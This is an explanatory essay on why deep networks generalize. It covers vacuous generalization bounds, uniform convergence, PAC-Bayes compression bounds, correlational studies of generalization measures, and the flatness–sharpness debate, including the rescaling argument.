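The puzzle about interpolators does not carry over directly to large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most of these models go through their training text only about once. A model's loss on a batch of text it has not yet trained on is close to a test on new data. The model normally does not fit its whole training set perfectly, so asking why it became this interpolator rather than a bad one wrongly assumes that it interpolates.

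Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, divide a language model's expected loss on new text into three parts:

test loss = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalization gap

The irreducible error comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The approximation gap is the amount by which the training loss exceeds that minimum, and the generalization gap is the difference between test loss and training loss. When models see their data only a few times, the generalization gap is extremely small compared with the other two parts. What mostly needs explaining is therefore why the training loss is as low as it is. For training in one pass, researchers have found that the loss approximately follows

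loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible error, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. More weights and more text both lower the loss.

We can still ask why the generalization gap does not grow with model size. Finzi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap for models with about one weight for every 20 training tokens, roughly the best ratio for a fixed compute budget. The bound depends on this ratio, on how much the loss varies from token to token, and on how much the loss rises when the weights are rounded to a few bits. The ratio is the same for small and large models, so the bound is lower for larger models because the other two quantities fall as models grow.

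However, a falling limit does not explain why the gap is so small. In a typical case, the limit is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of loss), almost as large as the training loss of about 2 nats.

The older question is becoming relevant again as developers run short of new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards training for many epochs, or passes, over a fixed body of text. After a few epochs, each additional pass helps less, and eventually further training raises the loss on held-out text.

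The question of why larger networks generalize better can rest on a false assumption. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports experiments that trained language models for up to 1,000 epochs to restore corrupted text. More distinct text delayed overfitting, but larger models began to overfit sooner. The models' task performance usually got worse much later than their loss did.

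The two measures can even give opposite results. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied further training on worked examples of long reasoning. Many epochs on a few examples gave better results than one epoch on more examples, although standard measures indicated overfitting. One difference was that models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%. The question here is why the models trained for more epochs finished more of their answers, and a theory about loss on new text may not answer it.

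## Why experiments cannot refute a valid but vacuous bound

Much of the mathematical work on generalization consists of bounds, which are proven upper limits on a model's true error. For large networks, the limit is often higher than any error a network could have, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. It can be a correct theorem, but no experiment can conflict with it. Experiments can still refute the causal claims that people attach to the theorem.

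### A limit of 1,490%

In the general form that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give, a bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and limits the true error as follows:

true error ≤ training error + ε

The probability is over random draws of the training set. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) describes δ as the chance that the bound fails because the training set is unusual. If δ is 0.05, the bound fails for at most one training set in 20.

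The simplest way to find ε is to count models. If a network has N weights and the computer stores each one in b bits, the network can express at most 2^(N·b) different models. For a single model chosen in advance, the training error is just an average over n independent examples. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that this average is more than ε away from the true error to 2·exp(−2nε²). Training could end at any of the models, so one adds up this chance over all of them. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

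ε = √((N·b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

For a million 32-bit weights, 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, this is

ε = √((22,180,710 + 3.7) / 100,000) ≈ 14.9

So the theorem guarantees that a network with zero training error has a true error of at most 1,490%. Inception's error was within this limit both when it trained on true labels and got 14% of new images wrong, and when it trained on random labels and got 90% wrong. A network that misclassified every image would also be within the limit. Bringing ε below 1 would require more than 11 million training examples, or a network that fits into about 18 kilobytes instead of 4 megabytes.

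Some researchers use "vacuous" more broadly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) applies the word to any bound that implies an error no better than random guessing, which is 90% for ten classes.

### The theorem, its application and the causal claim

If the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and the set of models was fixed before anyone saw the examples, then the bound holds with the stated probability. This is a mathematically proved theorem, so an experiment cannot refute it.

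Applying the theorem to a real network requires assuming that the theorem's conditions hold for the dataset. An experiment can show that this assumption is false.

A theorist may also claim that generalization depends on the quantity inside ε, here the number of weights. This is a causal hypothesis that neither the theorem nor its application implies. According to the formula, ε is about three times as large for a network with ten million weights as for one with one million. If the number of weights causes the gap, larger networks should therefore generalize worse. But beyond the point where networks can fit their training data perfectly, larger ones often generalize better. This counts against the causal hypothesis but not against the theorem, because the gaps of both networks are far below their limits. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that the theorem also doesn't imply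 that a small gap requires low complexity.

One might still hope that a proof gives the causal hypothesis some support. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) calls proofs of bounds very useful for establishing a causal relationship between a complexity measure and error. Its only objection is that almost all existing bounds are vacuous.

A quantity's presence in a valid bound is not evidence that it affects generalization. An upper bound on true error stays valid if one adds any positive number to it, such as a hundredth of the number of letters in the programmer's name. The resulting theorem relates true error to the programmer's name, and the bound need not be vacuous. In a less artificial example, *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) constructs computable bounds around any complexity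 measure the user chooses, including one that a neural network has learned.

### What a conflict with the data would refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory's empirical content is what it rules out. A vacuous bound rules out no error rate, so it has no empirical content about error.

Popper also ranked theories by how few observations could refute them. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) compares this idea with capacity. The two differ in detail, because Popper required only that some set of observations of a given size could refute the theory. But they are related, because if a class of models can fit any labels, no set of labels can rule the class out, and the counting bound for that class does not rule out any error rate.

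A non-vacuous bound can conflict with data. Suppose a bound with δ = 0.05 limits a network's true error to 20%, and the network then gets 30% of 10,000 new images wrong. A test of this size has less than a 0.1% chance of being off by even two percentage points, so unlucky test images cannot plausibly explain the gap.

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. In this case nobody would give up the theorem. The training set may have been one of the unusual 5%. The photographs may not have been independent, perhaps because many were near-duplicates. The new images may have come from a different source, or the researchers may have chosen the set of models after looking at the data. The researchers can check these possibilities separately, by drawing a new training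 set or removing the duplicates. Sterkenburg and colleagues call independent sampling from one distribution a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but not one that the generalization puzzle puts in doubt.

### Why noisy labels keep the gap open

The classical guarantee says that the gap shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. For models that interpolate noisy labels, this is impossible.

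Suppose that there are two classes and that chance flips 10% of all labels, both in the training set and among new cases. Even the best possible classifier then gets a share q = 10% of new cases wrong. An interpolator fits every training label, including the flipped ones, so its training error is zero and

generalization gap = true error − 0 ≥ q

The gap is at least 10 percentage points whether there are a thousand training examples or a billion. A learner that keeps interpolating noisy labels, however many it receives, therefore cannot be choosing from a class of finite capacity. The classical guarantee never applies to it, even if its true error is only slightly above the unavoidable 10%. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who give this derivation, conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous for such models. That is too strong if a vacuous bound is one that allows every error, because a limit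 of 15% would still exclude anything higher.

### A case where uniform convergence fails

The counting bound is a uniform convergence bound, so it limits the gap for every model in a class at once. After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to improve such bounds by narrowing the class to models that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no amount of narrowing works (*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, 2019).

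Their learner is a linear classifier, and each example has a label y of +1 or −1. A few of the input's coordinates carry a signal, equal to 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other coordinates, far more numerous than the n training examples, contain random noise z with a squared length of about 32. The classifier multiplies the signal by weights w₁ and the noise by weights w₂, and the sign of the total is its prediction. Starting from zero, gradient descent with a step size of 1 gives

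w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₙzₙ

The signal therefore contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the score of every example. Because there are so many dimensions, the noise in a new example is almost at right angles to w₂ and contributes almost nothing. But w₂ contains the noise of each training example, which adds about 32y to that example's score.

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total | Prediction |
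|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4y | about 0 | about 4y | Correct |
| Training | 4y | about 32y | about 36y | Correct |
| Training, with its noise reversed | 4y | about −32y | about −28y | Wrong |

The classifier labels nearly all new examples correctly but mislabels every example in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed. The noise is equally likely to point in either direction, so this copy is as likely a training set as the original.

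A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every classifier in the class on all training sets except a fraction δ. The excluded sets must be the same for every classifier, but each classifier has its own bad training set. Whichever sets one excludes, some classifier with almost no true error still has 100% error on one of the remaining sets. So the bound ε has to be close to 1, even if the class contains only classifiers with very low true error.

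Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They placed two classes of points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one class on each, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer ReLU network to tell the classes apart. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points.

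The proof covers only bounds on the gap in both directions, the kind existing techniques provide, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. It also does not contradict the theorem that learning requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains that the theorem is about whether a problem is learnable in general, whereas the puzzle about deep networks concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution.

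### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter also compared published bounds with experiments. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using training sets of different sizes. The bounds depended on how far the weights had moved from their starting values and on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input.

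Test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.43, where n is the size of the training set, while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error would fall by more than 60%, while the bounds would grow almost fivefold. The bounds rose because both kinds of norm increased with n. They behaved better with larger training batches.

This result is consistent with the theorems, because no network exceeded its limit, but it refutes the causal reading of them in this setting. If these norms determined how well networks generalize in the way the formula suggests, more data should have made the networks generalize worse, and it did not. Experiments can therefore test the causal claim behind a vacuous bound by checking whether the trend it predicts occurs, even though they cannot test the limit itself.

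### Whether tightness brings explanation

Replacing a vacuous bound with a tighter one may not help explain generalization, because the tightest bounds explain the least. Inception misclassified 14.25% of 10,000 held-out images. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true error is at most about 15.5%, with 95% confidence. This bound is very tight, but it doesn't explain why the network did well. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* contrasts this kind of check with a meaningful bound, which would predict how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions.

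Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) claim in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* that their bounds are both tight and explanatory. Unlike the counting bound, which treats all models alike, a PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior, a probability distribution over models fixed before seeing the data. ε is smaller if training produces models that were likely under the prior. The paper's prior favours models with short descriptions, so ε depends on the trained network's compressed size rather than its number of weights.

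To make networks compressible, they trained them along a limited number of random directions:

weights = starting weights + P × w

Here P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. The numbers in w are rounded to a few values and encoded efficiently. The best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes, and the bound limited its true error to 11.6%. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 58.2%, compared with about 90% for the best earlier bound of this kind.

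Lotfi and colleagues argue that compression alone can explain many facts about generalization. Convolutional networks had a better bound than fully connected ones on ordinary photographs, but a worse one after the researchers shuffled the pixels. With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for both, as it had to be, because a model that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 21 kilobytes to describe them, which is enough to make ε greater than 1 in the counting formula.

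These experiments manipulate the data, not compressibility. Shuffling the labels makes networks both less compressible and worse at generalizing, but one effect need not cause the other. Lotfi and colleagues claim only that compressibility implies generalization, not the reverse. They also acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better.

"PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization" lowers its CIFAR-10 error bound to 16.6% by using part of the training data to choose the prior. Nearly all the learning can then take place while choosing the prior, with the remaining examples serving only as a test set. The paper concludes that such bounds do not explain generalization, and that only a bound whose prior is chosen without the data covers the whole of learning.

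Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, object that even the bounds without this shortcut are tight for the wrong reason. The bound is the sum of the compressed network's training error and a complexity term. They found that this training error was large and that, as the training set grew, it rose until it was close to the compressed network's test error, while the measure of compressed size stayed almost flat. On their reading, the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression scheme.

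The flat measure is not a serious problem in itself, because the formula divides it by n and the complexity term still shrinks with more data. The large training error is a more serious problem, because the puzzle is why networks that fit their training data perfectly generalize, and a compressed network with a large training error does not fit its data perfectly. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted a similar difficulty in their linear example, where setting w₂ to zero produces a classifier with a good bound but does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes.

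The explanation is incomplete even for the compressed network. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this compressibility to the structure of real datasets, which is a premise about the data that does not follow from the theorem.

### What the bounds of 2026 add

Recent bounds apply to ordinary trained networks and are much tighter than earlier ones. Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler surrogate model that has a good bound, and measure on unlabelled images how often it disagrees with the network of interest. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so adding the bounds on the surrogate's error and on the disagreement gives a bound on the network's error. The calculation does not use the network's complexity, and it can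 certify that the network generalizes without explaining why.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a surrogate from the network itself. The surrogate classifies an image by a vote among the training images that produce the most similar activity in the network's last hidden layer. The bound is the sum of three quantities: the surrogate's error on held-out images, its disagreement with the network, and how much the network's predictions change when it is trained without those images.

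| Dataset | Lotfi and colleagues' limit | Göring and colleagues' limit | Test error of the latter's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6% | 44.6% | 19.4% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first limit applies to compressed networks and the second to an unmodified one. The second also relies on held-out images, which is largely why it is so tight, and it holds only for the distribution those images came from. Göring and colleagues calculated a separate limit for ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same classes as ImageNet, using its own labelled images. For one pretrained model, this limit was 43.0%, compared with 23.1% on ImageNet.

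Unlike most work on bounds, this paper directly tests its causal claim. The researchers trained networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushed apart the internal activity for images of the same class. Training accuracy still reached nearly 100%, but test accuracy fell towards chance. They conclude that the grouping of images by class inside the network is a cause of generalization.

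The experiment shows that the penalty ruins generalization without preventing memorization. It does not isolate the effect of grouping, because the penalty acts on every hidden layer and may have changed the learned function in other ways. The explanation may also be circular, because its measure of grouping is the surrogate's error on held-out images, which is very close to the test error that grouping is supposed to explain.

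Whether a bound is vacuous can also depend on how much data researchers use to calculate it. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of language models by counting the internal features they use. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 20.11 bits with 32,000 calibration samples and 14.84 bits with 200,000. Random guessing gives 15.62 bits, so only the larger sample produced a non-vacuous bound for the same trained model.

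### Can a loose bound explain?

If tightness is not sufficient for explanation, it may not be necessary either. A thermometer that always reads 50 degrees too high still shows correctly that a heater warms the room. Similarly, a bound could be far too high and still identify the quantity that matters, as long as that quantity and the error change together for the right reason.

Nagarajan and Kolter say a satisfactory bound should be small, apply to the network that SGD actually produces, change with the network's width and depth as the real gap does, rise with the share of random labels, and fall with more data at the observed rate. The last three criteria concern what-if questions in Woodward's sense, about how the gap would change if the network's size, the labels or the amount of data were different. A loose bound could meet all three.

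*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* takes the stricter view that a bound can explain the generalization of networks with many more weights than examples only if it is tight for them. That requirement is reasonable for explaining why the error is 5% and not 50%, but too demanding for explaining why the error falls when the network gets wider.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a bound that one could defend in this way. It depends on the effective dimension of each layer, roughly the number of directions in which the layer's activity varies substantially across the training examples:

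gap ≲ √((1/n) × sum over layers of (input width + output width) × effective dimension)

The symbol ≲ means the limit holds only up to constants and logarithmic factors, so the formula predicts trends but does not by itself give a percentage. A wider network can have a lower limit than a narrow one if its activity varies in far fewer directions, and in Li and Xu's experiments the overall complexity measure did fall as networks grew. Calculating the full bound from the training sample alone requires a further condition, which they leave as an open problem to verify.

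Effective dimension could still be only a by-product of whatever makes wide networks generalize, because the theorem would remain true either way.

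## What correlations across many trained networks can show

Researchers can test whether a quantity such as effective dimension tracks real errors by training many networks with different settings, calculating the quantity for each, and checking whether networks with higher values generalize worse. They call such a quantity a generalization measure. Common examples are norms, sharpness and the margin, which is how far a network's score for the correct label exceeds its next-highest score. Large studies of this kind have exposed many bad explanations, but they provide much weaker evidence that any measure causes good generalization.

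### How training settings confound the comparison

In the case a theorist hopes for, a setting such as the learning rate (another name for step size) affects the measure, and the measure affects the gap:

learning rate → sharpness → generalization gap

In the other case, the learning rate affects the two separately:

sharpness ← learning rate → generalization gap

In both cases, sharpness and the gap will usually be correlated when researchers vary the learning rate. But in the second case the learning rate is a confounder, a common cause of both, and changing sharpness alone would not change the gap.

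*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports a case where training settings distort the correlation between sharpness and test error. The correlation was strong among networks trained with the same kind of data augmentation, but weak or negative across networks trained with different kinds (0.30 in one case and −0.36 in another). Sharpness also tended to fall as the learning rate rose, whether or not a higher learning rate improved generalization. Even the strong correlations might therefore reflect the learning rate.

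A trend can also reverse when researchers pool different groups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. For example, deeper networks might have larger norms and lower error than shallow ones, even though a larger norm goes with higher error among networks of equal depth. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) found this kind of paradox among the models from a contest on predicting generalization, and concluded that a single score for all the models would have hidden it.

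### A score intended to remove confounding

In the first large study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They used every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, dropout, weight decay and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Repeated runs and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, because otherwise some networks would have fitted the training set more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap.

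They first calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, by comparing the networks two at a time:

τ = (pairs the measure and the gap rank the same way − pairs they rank in opposite ways) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if a measure ranks networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, −1 if it ranks them in the reverse order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. But a measure can get a high τ for a trivial reason. A measure that depended only on a network's depth, and was random among networks of equal depth, would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ among networks that differed in just one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average.

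Their third score was an explicit attempt to separate causes from confounded correlations. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of networks, note which one has the higher measure and which has the larger gap.
2. Choose up to two settings, such as depth and learning rate, and group the pairs by the values both networks have for them. If the chosen setting is depth, one group contains every pair in which the first network has two blocks of layers and the second has eight.
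3. Within the groups, calculate how much knowing which network has the higher measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. Divide this by the total uncertainty about the gap, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this for every choice of settings and keep the lowest result.

If depth alone produces the correlation, the correlation disappears among pairs of networks with the same two depths, and the score is zero. The number of weights, for example, depends only on depth and width, so it scores zero once both are known.

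The table gives results for six of the roughly 40 measures. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. The spectral bound combines the spectral norms of the layers with the distance the weights moved during training.

| Measure | Rank correlation (τ) | Average over single settings | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0.000 |
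| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.024 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.033 |
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| Spectral bound | −0.58 | −0.51 | 0.056 |

A version of sharpness that changes large weights more than small ones did best on the two correlations. The spectral bound got a slightly higher third score than sharpness, even though networks with a higher bound generalized better, which is the opposite of what the theory behind the bound suggests. The third score ignores the direction of a relationship, so a high value can be evidence against the causal claim a theorist wants to make.

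### The confounders that remain

The third score can remove confounding by two settings but not by three. Suppose depth, weight decay and batch size each affect both the measure and the gap. If researchers account for any two of them, the third can still produce a correlation that keeps the score above zero, even if the measure has no effect on the gap. With seven settings, at least five were always free to vary.

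*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) raises this objection and adds that taking all the settings into account would not help. Each combination of settings has only one network, so there would be nothing to compare and every measure would score zero. Repeated runs with different random starting weights would provide networks to compare, but the starting weights could also affect the measure and the gap separately.

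Another property of the trained network may also be responsible for the correlation. Jiang and colleagues assumed that settings affect the generalization gap only through some measure, but that measure need not be the one they were testing. For example, low sharpness could still be a by-product of learning a simple function, and the function's simplicity could be reducing the gap.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a much older classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Among all weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for the correct class, the algorithm picks the smallest, as measured by their norm. A theorem uses this norm to put an upper bound on the classifier's error, and the bound may even match the real error. But doubling the weights after training doubles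 the norm and leaves every prediction the same. The small norm results from the data and the algorithm, and does not itself make the error low.

### Judging a measure by its worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues also object to averages, which can hide consistent failures. They trained 10,000 networks, ten for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset. They then compared combinations that differed in only one setting, such as a depth of two blocks and a depth of three, and calculated

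sign error = share of comparisons in which the measure and the gap change in opposite directions

Guessing gives a sign error of 50%. Each of the 24 measures tested had a sign error of 100% for at least one change of setting, meaning that it moved the wrong way in every comparison involving that change.

Some measures were reliable over a narrower range. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, and on the house-number dataset alone, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of depth. The measures were harder to test on width because width barely affected the generalization gap. Of 4,000 possible comparisons between widths, only 328 showed differences large enough to distinguish from noise.

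The worst-case test refutes the claim that any of these measures determines the gap by itself across all the settings, but it does not show that none of them is a cause. A room can get colder when someone turns up the heater and opens a window, even though the heater warms the room. Similarly, extra depth might reduce error by reducing sharpness but increase it by more in some other way. Sharpness would then predict the wrong direction despite being a cause. Dziugaite and colleagues say they do not claim to identify causal relationships.

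Newer studies also find uneven results. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) finds that several promising measures remain unreliable when the learning rate varies but work much better when weight decay varies. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes "effective degree", a measure of complexity based on polynomials. In small image networks trained with 27 combinations of settings, effective degree correlated strongly with the generalization gap, sharpness correlated more weakly, and the norm of the weights correlated negatively. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tests measures in pairs, since one may capture what the other misses. But it also compares networks trained with different settings, so even if a pair predicted the gap perfectly, both measures could be by-products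 rather than causes.

### Measures that change when the error does not

Zhang and Louis looked for changes in training that barely affect test error and checked whether the measures also barely changed. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In each comparison they changed only the learning rate or the optimizer. The optimizers were SGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, and Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

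| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, with both rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about 10,000-fold |

Test error was similar in all three cases. A theorist who had tried only one optimizer could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the path norm depends on the amount of data. Zhang and Louis found a possible reason in linear regression. As data are added, a norm may keep changing or level off, depending on which perfectly fitting solution the algorithm tends to reach.

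The trend also reversed in experiments that randomized some of the training labels. As the share of random labels rose, the path norm of networks trained with SGD fell at a learning rate of 0.001 but increased at a learning rate of 0.1.

Other measures kept changing after the networks had fitted the training data. With SGD, ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs, and its path norm then slowly declined. With Adam, it took about 114 epochs, and the path norm kept rising. Zhang and Louis suggest that training continues to lower the loss by scaling up the network's scores, which makes the network more confident without necessarily changing which label scores highest.

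A measure can also fail by staying the same when the error changes. One well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure combines the norm of the weights with the amount of random noise they can tolerate. It is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm. But it had almost the same value on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, despite very different test errors, so it cannot explain why networks do better on digits than on CIFAR-10.

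### A measure based on functions

A different PAC-Bayes bound, from *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, did distinguish the three datasets. It uses the probability P that a function drawn at random, before any training, fits all n training labels. For two classes,

−ln(1 − true error) < (ln(1/P) + ln(n / δγ)) / (n − 1)

where δ is again the chance of an unusual training set and γ is the allowed chance of an unlucky draw from the functions that fit. If P is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, n is 10,000, and δ and γ are both 0.05, the error is at most about 9.7%. Labels that are harder to fit by chance have a smaller P, which raises the limit.

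With the datasets reduced to two classes, the bound ranked them correctly and fell at roughly the right rates as the amount of data increased. It also moved with test error when Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels of every handwritten digit in the same way. A fully connected network does not depend on pixel order, and neither its error nor the bound changed. For ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, test error rose from about 2% to about 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%.

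The bound does not depend on the optimizer, because calculating it does not involve a trained network. It passes that part of the test automatically, but it cannot explain why one optimizer leads to better generalization than another. Zhang and Louis estimate P with a Gaussian process that approximates an infinitely wide network, which leaves out how a real network's internal features adapt to the data. The bound also applies to a random function that fits the data, not to the network that training produced. Its success is still a correlation, because changing the dataset changes P and could also affect the error in other ways.

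### Could a rescaled measure survive?

Changing the path norm by a factor of a million hardly changed the generalization gap, which suggests that the path norm does not determine the gap.

However, changing the optimizer is a fat-handed manipulation, so another effect of the change could have cancelled out the effect of the path norm. That would be a surprising coincidence across many different changes, but these comparisons cannot rule it out. Two networks with similar test error may also have learned different functions, because they may make mistakes on different images.

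Zhang and Louis ran a cleaner test. In some networks, normalization between layers means that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the predictions. They proved that raising such a network's learning rate exponentially and adjusting its weight decay can make the weights grow by a constant factor at each step, while the network learns exactly the same function as in an ordinary run. At a factor of 1.0001, the weights would be about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. When they trained networks this way on handwritten digits, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. So the low error of these networks does not come from the raw size of their weights.

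Zhang and Louis also tested a possible defense of such measures, that nobody should use the raw size and that a suitably rescaled measure might work. They compared training runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and calculated how much each measure typically differed between them. The table gives median results over two datasets and three architectures.

| Measure | Typical ratio between runs with similar error |
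|---|---|
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Path norm divided by the margin | 2.6 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| PAC-Bayes measure adjusted for the size of each weight | 1.1 |
| Number of weights | 1.0 |

Rescaling barely stabilized the path norm, but it made the PAC-Bayes measure much more stable. The reply is therefore partly right, and the failure of a raw measure does not refute every version of it. However, the number of weights is perfectly stable here, because the architecture is fixed within each comparison, and it still predicts generalization poorly. Zhang and Louis accept that a useful measure must be stable, but that stability does not make it an explanation.

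A measure that depends only on the learned function does not change when the weights are rescaled in a way that preserves the function. But researchers can change such a measure only by changing the function, which could affect the error in other ways too. To show that the measure matters, they would have to change it in several different ways and find that the error changes as predicted each time.

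## Whether flatness causes generalization

Flatness correlated with generalization more strongly than most other measures in the correlational studies, and several groups have since tried to manipulate it directly. Their experiments count against the view that flatness alone makes a network generalize. It is less clear whether some form of flatness is necessary, or whether seeking flat solutions speeds up learning that something else makes possible.

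### Where the hypothesis comes from

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat solutions should generalize better because they take fewer bits to specify. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere in an interval of width Δ without noticeably raising the training loss. Picking out that interval from a range of width R takes about

log₂(R / Δ) bits

Doubling the width of the interval saves one bit, so doubling it for each of a million weights saves a million bits. The argument relies on the principle of minimum description length, which says that a short description that fits the data has probably captured a real pattern. A second argument is that the loss on new data resembles the training loss shifted slightly sideways, and a small shift barely raises the loss at a flat solution.

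The idea that flatness causes generalization became popular after Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that networks trained with large batches generalized worse and ended at sharper solutions. Many researchers concluded that the noise in small-batch SGD steers training towards flat solutions. However, *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) cites later findings that changing the learning rate can compensate for the effect of batch size. The original pattern is still easy to reproduce. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports large-batch solutions that were 11.8 times as sharp as small-batch ones, with test error 1.61 percentage points higher. But changing the batch size also changes other things that could affect the error, so neither Keskar's result nor Johannsen's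 shows that flatness lowered it.

### The rescaling argument

Most measures of sharpness use the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how it curves. At a minimum the slope is zero, so moving the weights by a small amount δ raises the loss by about

½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. Researchers usually summarize it by its trace or its largest eigenvalue. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is proportional to the average rise in loss when the weights move in a random direction. The largest eigenvalue gives the rise in the steepest direction.

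Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that sharpness of this kind can change while the network's function stays the same. Take a network with two positive weights that outputs a·relu(w·x), and train it on a single example, x = 1 and y = 1, with half the squared error as the loss. It fits the example whenever a × w = 1, and then

trace = w² + a²

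If a and w are both 1, the trace is 2. If w is 10 and a is 0.1, the network still computes the same function, but the trace is about 100. Making w larger and a smaller can raise the trace without limit.

Rescaling is an almost ideal intervention because it changes sharpness without changing the learned function. It refutes the claim that a finished network's raw sharpness affects its error. But sharpness could still influence which function training finds, and training may rarely produce networks like the rescaled ones. When Zhang, Reid and colleagues rescaled networks and continued training, sharpness quickly returned to a more typical value.

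The argument also leaves open measures that rescaling cannot change. One of these, adaptive sharpness, multiplies each second derivative by the sizes of the weights involved. In the example, the trace then becomes

a² × w² + w² × a² = 2

for both versions of the network. Another possibility is that the very flattest solutions generalize, even if many sharp ones do too. Rescaling cannot make a network arbitrarily flat, because w² + a² is never less than 2 when a × w = 1.

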